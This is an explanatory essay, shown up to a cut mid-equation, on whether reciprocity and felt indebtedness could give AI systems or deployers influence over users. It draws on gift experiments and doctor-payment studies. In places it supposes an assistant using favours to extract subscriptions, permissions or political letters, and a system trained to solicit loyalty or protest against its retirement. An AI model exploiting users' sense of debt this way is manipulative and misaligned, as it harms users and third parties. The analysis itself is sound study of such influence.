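# Reciprocity and felt indebtedness as channels of AI influence over users

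## What reciprocity and felt indebtedness are, and how AI could use them

Reciprocity means returning a benefit to whoever gave it. People find it harder to refuse a request from someone who has just helped them, so doing a favour gives a person a little influence over whoever accepts it. AI systems now do useful work for many people, often for free, so a helpful system, or the company behind it, might be able to win users' agreement in the same way.

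Suppose a baker gives two years of unsorted invoices to an AI assistant on a free plan. The assistant sorts them, identifies the missing ones and fills in the tax form, which saves the baker most of a weekend. A message below the finished form might then offer a paid subscription, ask for permission to read the shop's email, or invite the baker to write to a member of parliament against a law that the assistant's maker opposes. The baker may agree because the work showed that the product is worth paying for, which would be a sensible reason to subscribe, or because it felt rude to refuse after so much help. In both cases, the deployer, meaning the company or institution that offers an AI system to users and decides how it behaves, gets the agreement it wanted.

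### The rule and the feeling

In *The Norm of Reciprocity*, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960) gave the standard statement of the norm, which is that people should help, and should not injure, those who have helped them. He hypothesized that moral codes everywhere contain it, though not with full force towards children, the old or the disabled. He also noticed that someone who cannot get a thing by pointing to a duty can fall back on the norm and say, "Remember all I have done for you." This is the use that matters for the baker's letter to parliament. Sorting invoices has no bearing on whether the law is a bad one, but it could lend weight to a request that has little else to support it.

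The anthropologist Mauss (1925) had argued earlier, in *The Gift*, that a gift not yet repaid debases the person who accepted it. In the Polynesian, Melanesian and North-West American societies that *The Gift* compares, presents look voluntary, but people are obliged to give, accept and repay them. Refusing a present amounts to refusing friendship.

The idea that a favour creates a debt may be less universal than the habit of returning favours. Tsai and Choo (2025), in *Debts of Gratitude in Cross‐Cultural Perspective*, find "debts of gratitude" in Western philosophy but not in early Confucian thought. Ancient texts are weak evidence about how people feel today, but it would still be unwise to assume that users everywhere feel indebted when an assistant does them a favour.

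The sociologist Peter Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, thought that people repay favours they have no legal duty to return basically because they want the help to continue, and that the norm of reciprocity only reinforces this motive. His example is a man who keeps borrowing a neighbour's tools without doing anything in return. The neighbour may stop lending, become less friendly, trust him less and complain to others on the street. Blau lists guilt last, and it is the only penalty that doesn't depend on other people. Most of the others don't apply to an AI assistant. It will probably sort a baker's invoices next year whether or not the baker subscribed, and it does not gossip with other shopkeepers. A deployer could restore some penalties, for instance by cutting the free allowance, but then the baker would be responding to a price. If reciprocity itself influences users,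 it has to do so mainly through a norm they have internalised, which gives it weaker support than it has between neighbours.

Felt indebtedness is the uncomfortable sense of owing something to a benefactor. Zlatev and Rogers, in *Returnable Reciprocity*, say the reciprocity norm rests on the assumption that people repay favours to avoid this feeling. Gratitude is a pleasant feeling towards a benefactor, and it can lead people to repay a favour without any sense of debt. An indebted person wants to clear the debt and may be glad to see less of the helper afterwards, whereas a grateful person wishes the helper well and would like to stay close. One favour often produces both feelings, and psychologists dispute which of them moves people to repay. Peng, Malafosse and colleagues examine this question in *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity*.

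Several other things could produce the baker's yes:

- Liking. The assistant was pleasant and patient. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), a paper on persuasion by language models, follows the psychologist Robert Cialdini in treating liking and reciprocity as separate principles of influence. People help those they like even when the request is uncomfortable, and they need not have received anything first.
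- Trust in competence. An assistant that got the tax form right is probably worth listening to about taxes. This should not carry over to a letter to parliament, unless the baker takes skill with invoices for good judgment in general.
- Habit. After a month of clicking "accept", the baker clicks "accept".
- Information. The saved weekend is evidence about what a subscription would be worth.

Felt indebtedness should leave a different pattern. Compliance should grow with the size of the favour, be greater towards the helper than towards an equally good stranger, extend to requests unrelated to the help, and fade once the person has returned the favour. The obligation effect is the part of a person's compliance caused by felt indebtedness rather than by trust, liking or information. Nobody can determine its size from the baker's yes alone.

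### Gifts, sales and bribes

In a paid exchange, the parties agree on what each will give. A gift comes with no agreed return, though the giver may well hope for one. A bribe is a benefit given to someone, such as an official or a purchasing manager, on the understanding that they will breach their duty to the people they are supposed to serve. A gift to the same person without that understanding might still influence their decision, and they could honestly deny having agreed to anything.

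A gift can bind more tightly than a contract, which Blau explains using the example of a mortgage. The interest covers the banker's costs and risks, so the borrower owes money but not gratitude. If the banker lends without adequate collateral, however, that trust is a favour on top of the transaction, and the borrower feels personally obliged. Favours create obligations that nobody has specified. A host who gives a formal dinner expects an invitation back and would be put out by a quick lunch, but can hardly say so. Because the dinner has no price, it is never clear when the guest has repaid it. Blau also reports an extreme view from the sociologist Georg Simmel, that nobody can fully repay a first kindness, because it alone was spontaneous and everything after it is a response.

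An open-ended debt also gives the giver an advantage over a seller, who has no further claim once paid. The giver can choose later what to ask for, and can ask for more than the gift was worth.

On this reasoning, an assistant that does what a subscriber paid for is like the mortgage and should create little felt indebtedness. Giving a user extra credits when they hit a limit at midnight is more like the loan without collateral. Free plans are harder to classify. A user who thinks advertising or personal data pays for the service may see it as a trade and feel they owe nothing, while another may see the same service as generous.

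The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* entry explains that philosophers who write on gratitude mostly ask when a person owes it. Several argue that help given to gain standing to demand a return is closer to a loan than a gift, and that a later demand, or an attempt to use the favour to guilt the recipient into something, can cancel any gratitude owed. An AI's message that read "after everything I did for your invoices" might therefore undermine itself. But someone who no longer owes any gratitude may still feel awkward about refusing.

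### Who the creditor could be

The baker might feel indebted to the AI system itself and repay it with a high rating, wider permissions, patience with its mistakes, loyalty when a better rival appears, or protest when the deployer retires it. Training could lead the system to ask for these things whether or not it wants them.

The deployer is the more obvious beneficiary. It has uses for subscriptions, data and political support, and it decides where the request appears. It could even arrive at the effect by accident. A company that tries its upgrade message at twenty different moments and keeps the one that sells best may settle on the minute after a finished task, without anybody in the building having thought about debts. (The minute after a finished task is also when the evidence of usefulness is freshest, so good sales at that point would not prove that guilt was at work.)

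A sponsor may pay for the deployer's service. For example, a drug company might fund a free assistant for doctors in the hope of gaining prescriptions. A doctor who has never heard of the sponsor cannot feel indebted to it, but the sponsor can still gain if the doctor feels obliged to the assistant and the assistant recommends the sponsor's drug. *The Gift* quotes a Maori informant, Tamati Ranaipiri, who describes a similar chain. In his account, if you give me a valuable object and I pass it to a third person who later gives me something in return, I must hand that return to you because it carries the spirit of your original gift. The sponsor is like the first owner, the assistant is like the go-between, and the doctor is like the third person, who can reciprocate without knowing where the gift came from.

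Researchers who study AI persuasion already have names for such tactics. The taxonomy in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes "Favor", which means doing something for someone in the hope of a return. (Its "Reciprocity" label means adapting to a person's arguments or way of speaking.) *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter* (2026), which classifies the turns in conversations about charitable donations, has separate labels for reciprocity, pre-giving and debt. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the closest label is "Guilt Trip", which means inducing feelings of responsibility or obligation to influence a decision. Labels like "Debt" and "Guilt Trip" fit a system that talks about what the user owes, but the message under the baker's tax form need not mention the help at all.

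### What has to hold for the channel to work

Five conditions must hold in turn for felt indebtedness to give an AI system or its deployer worrying influence.

1. The user receives a benefit, and sees it as one. This is the easiest link to check, with records of AI products in use and with users' own estimates of the time they saved. It can still fail, because people get used to things. Help that comes every day at no charge may come to seem like running water.

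2. The user credits the benefit to an agent. People can be glad *that* something happened without being grateful *to* anyone. Most philosophers think that gratitude proper needs an agent, and they treat the prospector who thanks a mountain for its gold as glad or as muddled. Karen Bardsley disagrees: on her view it is enough that the benefit was undeserved and did not come from an accidental or regrettable feature of its source. A system that engineers built to be helpful would seem to pass that test. For influence, though, a mistaken debt is as good as a real one, so the matter is empirical. Experiments with computers, robots and chatbots bear on it, above all the same-agent test, which compares how much people help the agent that helped them with how much they help an identical one that did not.

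3. The user feels a debt, as well as pleasure or relief. Some philosophers hold that a benefactor must bear a cost to deserve gratitude. Critics reply that this would rule out gratitude to an omnipotent god, who gives up nothing, and defenders can answer that even a god forgoes helping someone else. An assistant is in roughly the god's position, since a few seconds of computing cost its deployer very little. If people scale the debt to the giver's cost, it should be tiny. If they scale it to their own saved weekend, or to what an accountant would have charged, it could be large. Experiments between people can separate the two, provided that they measure indebtedness and gratitude with different questions, and the same questions can then go to users of chatbots.

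4. A request arrives while the debt lasts. Debts of this kind can be cheap to clear. Blau observes that warm thanks may properly repay even a time-consuming service, so a user who types "thank you so much" may already feel even. The evidence here comes from experiments that vary the delay between favour and request, and from observation of when real products ask for things.

5. Compliance costs the user or someone else something. A baker who subscribes and is happy with the subscription has lost nothing, whatever the motive was. The cost may be money, privacy or political support that the baker would otherwise have withheld. Or it may be a third-party cost, meaning harm from a returned favour that falls on someone other than giver and recipient. Third-party costs deserve particular suspicion because the person who feels the debt can settle it with somebody else's money or health. To find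 them, researchers need records of both the gifts and the later decisions, along with some standard for what a good decision would have been.

Each link sounds plausible on its own, but the whole chain could still be unlikely. If five independent links each held seven times in ten, all five would hold only about one time in six. The real links are surely not independent, but each still needs its own evidence.

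Medicine is the main comparison because it has the best records for the last link. Drug companies often give doctors meals and other small gifts, and public databases list many of these payments alongside what the doctors prescribe. Governments and hospitals have tried both publicizing the gifts and banning them. Patients have no part in the gifts, but they take the drugs and often pay for them.

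## Experiments on gifts and favours between people

Neighbours have a history with each other, so it is hard to tell what effect a single favour between them had. Psychologists have avoided this problem by doing small favours for strangers at random and then asking for something.

In the best-known of these experiments, Dennis Regan (1971) paired each student with a confederate, an assistant who posed as a fellow participant. Some students got a soft drink from the confederate, some got one from the experimenter, and some got none. Later the confederate asked the student to buy raffle tickets. Students bought more when the drink had come from the confederate. Regan had also made the confederate seem pleasant to some students and unpleasant to others, but this had only a weak effect on sales. He concluded that the students were responding to a pressure to reciprocate rather than to liking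 for the confederate.

A free drink might cheer people up and make them more likely to agree to anyone's request. Regan's design controls for this by having the experimenter give some students the drink, which should cheer them up just as much. In this respect, it resembles the later same-agent test. But the confederate would see how many tickets each student bought, so the students may only have wanted to avoid looking stingy.

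Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, tested whether people return a favour even when the person who did it won't find out. They randomly assigned 166 undergraduates to receive a small favour or not, and then made a request. Some students expected the favour-doer to learn whether they had complied, and others expected the favour-doer never to know. The favour appeared to raise compliance in both cases, though students complied more when the favour-doer would know. So people seem to repay favours partly to be seen doing so and partly for private reasons. Jerry Burger and colleagues (2009) also found that people returned a favour when the person who had done it was absent.

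The reciprocity people show in private matters most for AI, where most of the social penalties for ingratitude are missing. In these experiments, however, "private" means only that the answers were hidden from the favour-doer. The researchers still counted them, and some students may have guessed that they would.

Raffle tickets cost the buyer a little money and hurt nobody else. Boster, Fediuk and Kotowski found that a favour no longer made people more likely to comply when the request was antisocial, but an experiment by two economists suggests that this limit doesn't always protect third parties.

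### A gift at the client's expense

Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, built a small market in which one person buys on behalf of another, as a purchasing manager or a doctor does. The American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), a summary of the research, puts the number of participants at 740, all undergraduates in Munich. Each round involved a decision maker, a client and two producers, and went like this:

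1. One of the producers receives an extra token and either keeps it or passes it on. If the producer passes it on, it doubles, and the decision maker gets two tokens. The decision maker cannot refuse them.
2. The decision maker sees the two products. Each is a lottery with two equally likely payoffs for the client, for example 5 or 11 tokens from one product and 3 or 17 from the other.
3. The decision maker picks one. The producer who makes the sale earns 16 tokens and the other earns nothing. The decision maker earns a fixed wage of 20 tokens either way, with instructions to choose in the client's best interest.
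4. Everybody moves on to new, anonymous partners, for 20 rounds in all.

The producer decides whether to give the gift before seeing the products, so the gift can't be a sign of quality. Producers learn only their own total at the end, not which product the decision maker chose, so they can't reward loyalty later. Clients don't see the choice either. A purely selfish decision maker would have no reason to favour anyone, and one with any concern for the client would pick the better lottery.

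In a baseline version without gifts, decision makers picked the better lottery. Their choices matched what clients said they would have chosen 92% of the time, so confusion about the lotteries does not explain any later distortion.

In the final estimates, reported in the online appendix to Malmendier and Schmidt's *You Owe Me*, receiving the gift raised the chance of choosing the giver's product by 29 percentage points over the baseline. When the producer could have given the gift but kept it, the chance fell 15 points below the baseline. The gap between a gift and a withheld gift is therefore 44 points, of which about two thirds is the effect of receiving the gift and one third is punishment for withholding it. Without the baseline, all 44 points would have appeared to be the effect of receiving the gift, overstating that effect by about half. In the 2012 working paper, which had 356 participants,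 the gap was 47 points.

The two effects also occur under different conditions. When the giver's product was slightly better than its rival, decision makers mostly chose it anyway, and the gift added only 5 points. But when that producer kept the token instead of giving it, decision makers chose its product about 35 points less often, so some clients missed out on the better product. When the two products had equal expected value, the gift added 39 points. When the giver's product was worth 6 tokens less on average, and was clearly worse regardless of attitude to risk, the gift still added 27 points.

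The gift swayed decision makers less when they were buying for themselves than when they were buying for a client. For those buying for themselves, it added 19 points overall, and nothing when the giver's product was clearly worse. This is somewhat shaky evidence that people are more generous with other people's money, because students in the same session may resemble each other. Once the estimates allow for this, the overall difference between buying for a client and buying for oneself is no longer statistically significant. The difference for clearly worse products is large, at 34 points, but its significance is borderline.

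Decision makers would harm a client only up to a point. In a few extra rounds, where the giver's product was worth 16 tokens less on average, giving the gift no longer helped the giver more than withholding it.

Two further variations help show whether people's sense of debt depends on how much the giver gave up or on how much the recipient gained. Normally the producer gave up one token and the decision maker gained two. In one variation the producer gave up two tokens for the same gain of two, and the gift added 24 points. In the other the producer gave up two and the decision maker gained only one, and the gift added 22. Neither figure differs significantly from the original 29. Doubling the giver's sacrifice did not increase loyalty, which is some evidence that an AI assistant's low running costs would not protect its users from feeling they owe something. The amounts were tiny, though,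 and students may not have bothered to distinguish one token from two.

### Why the usual theories struggle

Malmendier and Schmidt chose the payoffs so that most economic models of why people care about others would predict no favouritism.

A decision maker who wants to maximise everybody's total earnings would choose the product that is better for the client, because exactly one producer earns 16 tokens whichever product sells. Someone who dislikes inequality would make the same choice, because the decision maker is always at least as well off as everybody else and can't reduce the inequality between the producers, but can help the client. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person can't improve that person's payoff, because after a gift one producer ends up with nothing whichever product sells.

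Other models let people reward those who seem to be kind types. For a gift to reveal a kind type, selfish producers must sometimes keep the token. A selfish producer keeps it only if

$$1 + 16\,p_{\text{withheld}} \geq 16\,p_{\text{given}}$$

where each $p$ is the chance of making the sale. That requires the gift to raise the chance of a sale by no more than 1/16, or about 6 points. The actual figure was 44. Any selfish producer who understood the market would give, so a gift was no evidence of kindness.

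A last group of models assumes that people respond to intentions. In these models the gift must count as kind, because it leaves the decision maker better off. But the decision makers agreed strongly that the producer wanted to influence them, and much less that the producer wanted to be nice. Their average answers were 1.42 and 3.92, on a scale from 1 (full agreement) to 6 (no agreement). This evidence is weaker than the case against the other models because it rests on the questionnaire. The equations themselves allow an outcome in which producers give and decision makers favour them, as the proofs in the appendix show.

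Malmendier and Schmidt's own model says that a gift changes how much the recipient cares about the giver. Each person's utility is their own payoff plus a weighted sum of other people's:

$$U_i = m_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\, m_j$$

Suppose the decision maker starts with the same weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, on everyone else, and the gift multiplies the giver's weight by $k$. Let $\Delta$ be the client's average loss from getting the giver's product. The decision maker favours the giver if $16k\alpha > 16\alpha + \alpha\Delta$, which simplifies to $k > 1 + \Delta/16$. For a loss of 6 tokens, $k$ only has to exceed 1.375. If the decision maker bears the loss personally, it counts in full instead of being multiplied by $\alpha$, and the condition becomes $k > 1 + \Delta/(16\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, $k$ would have to exceed 2.5 for the same loss. The same gift can therefore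 lead a decision maker to favour the giver when a client bears the loss, but not when the decision maker does.

In this model the weight rises only if the giver does more than the recipient expected, and falls if the giver does less. The model accounts for the punishment of producers who kept the token. It would also mean help a user has come to expect creates little loyalty, while taking that help away could cause resentment.

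### Disclosure, larger gifts and shared profits

Malmendier and Schmidt then tried some common remedies. The table shows the gift's effect in each version of the experiment, in percentage points above the no-gift baseline.

| Version | All products | Giver's product clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gift | +29 | +27 |
| Client sees the gift and the choice | +22 | +7 |
| Client sees both and can punish | +21 | +16 |
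| Gift three times as large | +16 | +11 |
| Client shares profits with the decision maker | +25 | +2 |
| Client could share profits but doesn't | +39 | +56 |

Disclosure laws are partly meant to make people behave better by letting others see what they accepted. Here the decision makers knew that the client would see both the gift and the choice, yet on average they favoured the giver nearly as often as they did without disclosure. The second column is more encouraging, because disclosure cut the effect from 27 points to 7 where the harm to the client was most blatant. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). I think disclosure may deter favours that nobody could defend but not those that are arguable. If so, adding a power to punish should have helped at least as much, and it didn't.

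Tripling the gift weakened its effect by 13 points, though this drop is only marginally significant. Producers expected a larger gift to work better: in the working paper, 92% of them gave the large gift, against about 72% for the small one. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that decision makers may have come to expect the large gift and so felt less grateful for it, or that its size may have made the attempt at influence too obvious. The result is decent evidence that a small gift can be enough to influence a decision, but it does little to show that large gifts are generally safer.

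Profit sharing gave the decision maker 10% of whatever the client earned. It removed nearly all of the gift's effect when the giver's product was clearly worse, but made little difference on average. Only about a quarter of the clients in the working paper offered it. Withholding an incentive that people know about can apparently do more damage than having none available, because when a client could have shared profits and didn't, decision makers turned against the client and became 27 percentage points more likely than in the baseline to choose the clearly worse product, even when its producer had kept the token.

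### Gifts in shops, letterboxes and workplaces

*Hidden Persuaders* (Maréchal and Thöni, 2018) tested gifts in real businesses rather than in a laboratory market, which lasts about an hour and whose participants know they are being studied. Five sales representatives of a consumer goods company visited 220 Swiss drug stores and pharmacies. On 109 randomly chosen visits they began by handing over six tubes of toothpaste, worth about 10 francs in total, and on the other 111 they gave nothing. Gifts were familiar in this trade but usually came after a deal, so one at the start would have been a surprise.

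Average revenue per visit was more than twice as high with a gift as without one. By chance, the visits without gifts included more shops from the company's lowest sales category. Adjusting for this and for the timing of visits reduces the estimated gain from 79 francs per visit to 58, which is still significant. A profit margin of 18% would cover the cost of the toothpaste given as a gift. The buyers ordered on the spot, so they had no time to try the toothpaste and judge its quality.

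The whole gain came from meetings with store managers, where average revenue rose from 61 francs without the gift to 271 with it. In meetings with ordinary staff, it was 46 francs without the gift and 45 with it. This does not fit well with the Munich results, because most of the managers owned their shops and were spending their own money, whereas the staff were spending somebody else's. Possible explanations are that staff had less freedom to place orders and that, in a separate survey, only 38% of ordinary staff said they kept such gifts for themselves. The experiment shows a gift influencing business decisions, but it does not show that a third party bore the cost.

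The experiment also does not isolate felt indebtedness, because the manager and the representative would probably meet again, and a manager might place an order to maintain a useful relationship.

Over the 82 first meetings, average revenue was 23.5 francs without the gift of toothpaste and 11.1 with it. That drop is not significant on its own, but the gift did significantly worse at first meetings than at later ones. Maréchal and Thöni warn that they had not planned the comparisons by rank or familiarity, and neither is significant after correcting for the number of subgroups they could have examined. If the pattern is real, the reason may be that a present from a stranger looks like a sales trick. But the students in Munich were strangers too, and they reciprocated even though they recognised the trick.

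Larger gifts did work better in a charity mailing by Armin Falk (2007), who sent about 10,000 letters asking for donations. Enclosing a small gift raised the frequency of donations by 17%, and a large gift raised it by 75%. The recipients were giving their own money to a good cause, so they had no client to betray and no reason to resist the gift's influence. A large gift in an unsolicited letter is also unexpected, unlike a gift that nine in ten producers give. I would not draw a general rule about gift size from either experiment.

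Gifts from governments may also create goodwill. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) found that households helped by a large anti-poverty programme in Uruguay were 21 to 28 percentage points more likely to favour the government that had introduced it. This case is more like the baker's letter to parliament than the toothpaste case is, but a household that has just received money also has good reasons besides felt indebtedness to like the government that sent it.

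Employers get less in return for gifts. Uri Gneezy and John List (2006) hired people for short jobs and surprised some of them with higher pay than advertised. Those workers worked harder than the others for the first few hours, but then the difference disappeared. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2021) reports three field experiments that varied both the employer's gifts and workers' pay rates to compare the response to gifts with the response to money. Gifts did not make people work faster, although they sometimes led people to do extra work. It may be easier to return a favour by agreeing to one request than by working harder for hours. Most requests from an AI product, such as to subscribe or grant a permission, only require the user to agree once.

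Felt indebtedness also fades with time. Burger and colleagues (1997) found that a favour raised compliance when the request followed within a few hours at most, but not after a longer gap. That is long enough for a request that appears directly below a tax form the assistant has just finished. A deployer would have trouble relying on last month's help, unless the assistant did something new for the user every day.

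### Is it debt or gratitude?

All of these experiments measured what people did after a favour, but most did not establish what they felt. Goei (2003), in *The Path from Favors to Compliance*, points out that researchers usually attribute the effect to an obligation to repay, although other explanations exist and often get mixed up with it. Two later experiments measured obligation and gratitude separately and found that the two can be told apart. Their results supported gratitude as the reason for compliance.

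The evidence for obligation in *You Owe Me* is less clear than the title suggests. In the working paper, 62.5% of the decision makers admitted that the gift had strongly influenced them. Of those who did, two thirds strongly agreed that they liked the giver better, and just over half that the giver deserved the sale. Only one in five strongly agreed that they had felt obliged to buy. People may be reluctant to admit to feeling obliged, and saying that the giver "deserves" the sale is close to saying that the giver "is owed" it. But a good part of the 29 points could come from liking produced by the gift rather than from obligation.

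Hoyer and van Winden (2025), in *The Impact of Gifts and Shared Experiences on an Investor-Manager Relationship*, found a similar effect with a different design. An investor picked an anonymous manager, who received 10 extra units of experimental money and could keep them or give the investor twice as many. The manager then ran a project for the investor with random odds of success, and afterwards the investor either stayed with that manager or switched to a new one. Investors switched 37 percentage points less often after a gift than after a withheld one. Like the 44 points in Munich, this figure combines reward for giving with punishment for withholding, because the treatment had no version in which gifts were impossible. In another treatment, the manager ran an unrelated project at the start instead of deciding about a gift. Whether that project succeeded affected investors' later decisions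 no more than it did when they had no manager at all, so sharing good luck with a manager was not enough to create loyalty.

Investors who reported stronger positive emotion towards a generous manager also said they were more likely to stay (a correlation of 0.41). Feeling obliged had almost no correlation with staying (0.06). These figures are rough because they come from only 29 investors, who described their own feelings afterwards. Hoyer and van Winden take them as a sign that gifts work through an emotional bond, and suggest that people feel obliged by a small gift when it comes from a stranger rather than a friend.

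Some researchers also doubt that the recipient has to see a good intention, or any intention, behind a gift. An experiment by Christina Strassmair (2009) supports this doubt. She varied the chance that the recipient of a transfer would be able to return anything. The giver is more likely to be hoping for a profit when that chance is high, but recipients returned just as much. If people respond to the benefit and don't look closely at the motive, an AI system's favours could work even if it didn't have intentions or seem to have them.

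Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychological, Computational, and Neural Foundations of Indebtedness*, give motives a larger role. They combined a questionnaire, brain imaging and a game in which another player could spend money to spare the participant pain. In their model, indebtedness consists of guilt and obligation. Recipients feel guilty about what the help cost if they think the helper acted out of care, and obliged if they think the helper expects something back. Both feelings lead people to repay. On this account, a user who realises that a generous company expects something back would stop feeling guilty and start feeling obliged. This may be why the students in Munich could accurately identify the producers' motive and still give them the sale.

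## Payment records and prescribing: what small gifts do to doctors

The students in Munich chose lotteries for clients they never met, and only a few tokens were at stake. A doctor who prescribes a drug also chooses for somebody else, often after eating a lunch that the drug's maker paid for. In the United States, both the lunches and the prescriptions are on public record, so researchers can look outside the laboratory for harm to third parties.

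The lunches usually come with detailing, in which drug company representatives visit doctors to promote products, often bringing food or small gifts. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties* reports that 67% of American doctors received something from industry between 2015 and 2017, most commonly food and drink. The sums are mostly small. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing Costs* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) found a median of $138 per recipient in the 2013 records. The mean was much higher, at $1,750, because a few doctors earn large fees.

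### Joining the two sets of records

Since August 2013, drug and device companies have had to report their payments and gifts in Open Payments, a public US database that covers doctors and other clinicians. An entry gives the doctor's name and address, the date, the value, the kind of benefit and the drug the company was promoting. Medicare, the public insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled, records how often each doctor prescribes each drug. Researchers link the two sets of records by matching the names and addresses to doctors' national identification numbers. They can then see, for instance, how many lunches a doctor accepted from the maker of a cholesterol drug and how often that doctor chose it over its rivals.

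Open Payments leaves out free drug samples for patients, which are a kind of favour too. It also doesn't record visits where a representative talked about a drug but brought nothing.

The best-known study of this kind is *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries*, by DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016). They studied the most-prescribed brand in each of four common drug classes. The 279,669 doctors in their sample had received 63,524 payments connected with these brands. Meals made up 95% of the payments and cost less than $20 on average. They compared doctors who had received a single meal promoting a given brand with doctors who had received none.

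The results are odds ratios. If a brand has a share $p$ of a doctor's prescriptions in its class, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. The odds ratio is the odds for doctors who received one meal divided by the odds for doctors who received none. The last column below converts each ratio into a share, using the brand's average share as a rough starting point.

| Promoted brand | Rivals in its class | Average share | Odds ratio, one meal | Implied share |
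|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor) | Other statins, for cholesterol | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic) | Other beta-blockers, mostly for blood pressure | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (Benicar) | Two related groups of blood pressure drugs | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) | Other antidepressants of two common types | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

Doctors prescribed the antidepressant Pristiq about twice as often after one cheap meal, but they still rarely chose it. Its prescribing rate changed by fewer percentage points than those of the other three drugs.

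Doctors who accepted more meals prescribed more of the promoted brand. According to the trade news site Fierce Pharma, Crestor's share of prescriptions was just over 8% among doctors with no meals, nearly 14% among those with three, and over 15% among those with four. Bystolic's share was about 3% with no meals and over 16% with four or more. Meals costing more than $20 were also associated with more prescribing, except for Pristiq. Prescribing of Pristiq also declined after the third day with a meal, according to Becker's ASC's *A $20 meal may entice physicians to prescribe certain drugs*.

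A conference abstract by DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues uses the same data to compare meals with fees. Across the four drugs, doctors who received honoraria, which averaged $1,065, had odds ratios between 1.20 and 2.03, while the range for a single meal was 1.18 to 2.18. A fee worth more than fifty lunches was therefore associated with about the same difference in prescribing as one lunch. The comparison is loose because doctors who earn fees are a different group from those who receive only meals, but doctors do not appear to have been selling prescriptions at a set price.

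Medicare patients typically paid $1 for a month's supply of a preferred generic and $38 to $80 for a brand-name drug, DeJong told the cardiology news site TCTMD (*When Industry Pays for Meals*). According to UCSF's *With a Free Meal from Pharma* (2016), the generics in these classes are thought to work as well as the brands, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left all four brands off its list of covered drugs.

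### Gifts in Washington, and what the reviews add

Wood, Podrasky and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia*, looked at everything a doctor prescribed rather than single drugs. Washington had its own reporting law, which also covered nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Of 2,873 people who prescribed to Medicare patients there in 2013, 1,122 had received gifts from drug companies. Their prescriptions cost $135 on average and 33.5% were for brand-name drugs, compared with $85 and 25.7% for the other prescribers.

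The differences also appeared among prescribers who received less than $500 over the year. Their prescriptions cost $114 on average, and 30.3% were for branded drugs. For those who received more than $500, the figures were $189 and 39.9%. "Gifts" here includes cash, and a few prescribers received more than $200,000, so the group above $500 has little in common with a doctor who accepts an occasional meal.

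These averages don't adjust for specialty, and cancer specialists prescribe more expensive drugs than family doctors whether or not they receive gifts. When Wood and colleagues compared prescribers within the same specialty, those who received gifts had significantly more expensive prescriptions in six specialties, including general internal medicine and family medicine. They found no significant difference in eleven others, although some of those groups were small.

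Reviews that pool many such studies find the same association nearly everywhere:

- Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues (2017), in *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, covered 19 studies published between 1972 and 2016. In 15 of them (79%), contact with companies consistently went with more prescribing of the promoted drug, worse prescribing or higher costs. The other four had mixed results. Six studies could be combined, and gave an odds ratio of 2.52.
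- Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, covered 36 studies. Thirty (83%) found a positive association in every analysis they ran, and none found only null results. Counting analyses instead of studies, the score was 89 out of 101.
- Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management prescribing practices*, reviewed ten American studies of painkillers, mainly opioids. In 38 of 44 comparisons, doctors with payments or other contacts prescribed or spent more. The remaining six comparisons looked at restrictions on marketing, and there prescribing went down.

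Agreement on this scale is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be misleading if most of the studies share a flaw. Mitchell and colleagues rated 21 of their 36 studies as having a serious risk of bias, and 13 of the 19 studies in the earlier review looked at only a single point in time.

### Why companies' choice of doctors matters

Suppose one doctor prescribes a drug forty times a month and a colleague prescribes it ten times. A representative with one lunch to give will probably take it to the first doctor, to protect the existing sales and perhaps add to them. Even if the lunch changes nothing, the records will show that the doctor who got it prescribes four times as much. If the representative visits the heaviest prescribers most often, the records will also show prescribing rising with the number of lunches, which looks like a dose-response effect even if the lunches have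 no influence on prescribing.

The Washington figures are what one would expect if companies do choose in this way. Prescribers who received gifts wrote an average of 892 prescriptions each, compared with 389 for those who didn't. Wood and colleagues accept that the causation could run the other way, but argue that gifts would then still help to maintain the prescribing that companies like. That doesn't follow, because these doctors might have prescribed the same drugs without the gifts.

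DeJong and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by adjusting for specialty, region, practice size, the doctor's volume of prescriptions in the drug class and the doctor's general preference for brand-name drugs, among other things. These adjustments rule out a general preference for brands as the explanation for the remaining association, but not an existing preference for Crestor in particular. That possibility is harder to dismiss because the prescriptions covered all of 2013 and the payments only August to December, so much of the prescribing came before any of the recorded meals. DeJong and colleagues describe the result only as an association.

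### Following the same doctor before and after a meal

A better comparison is between the same doctor's prescribing before and after a payment. Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller made this comparison for drugs covered by Medicare's prescription plan. As Medical Xpress (2020) reported, they found that prescribing of the promoted drug rose by about 4% on average in the year after a payment, well below what some earlier studies had suggested. They also found no sign that doctors moved to higher-quality drugs, which the industry's defenders say should happen after an informative visit.

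Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, applied the method to cancer drugs that doctors give by infusion or injection. Nearly all the payments (97%) were meals, and nine in ten were worth less than $35. Their main equation is

$$y_{pdt} = \sum_{r \neq -1} \beta_r D^{r}_{pdt} + \delta_{pd} + \delta_{dt} + \varepsilon_{pdt}$$

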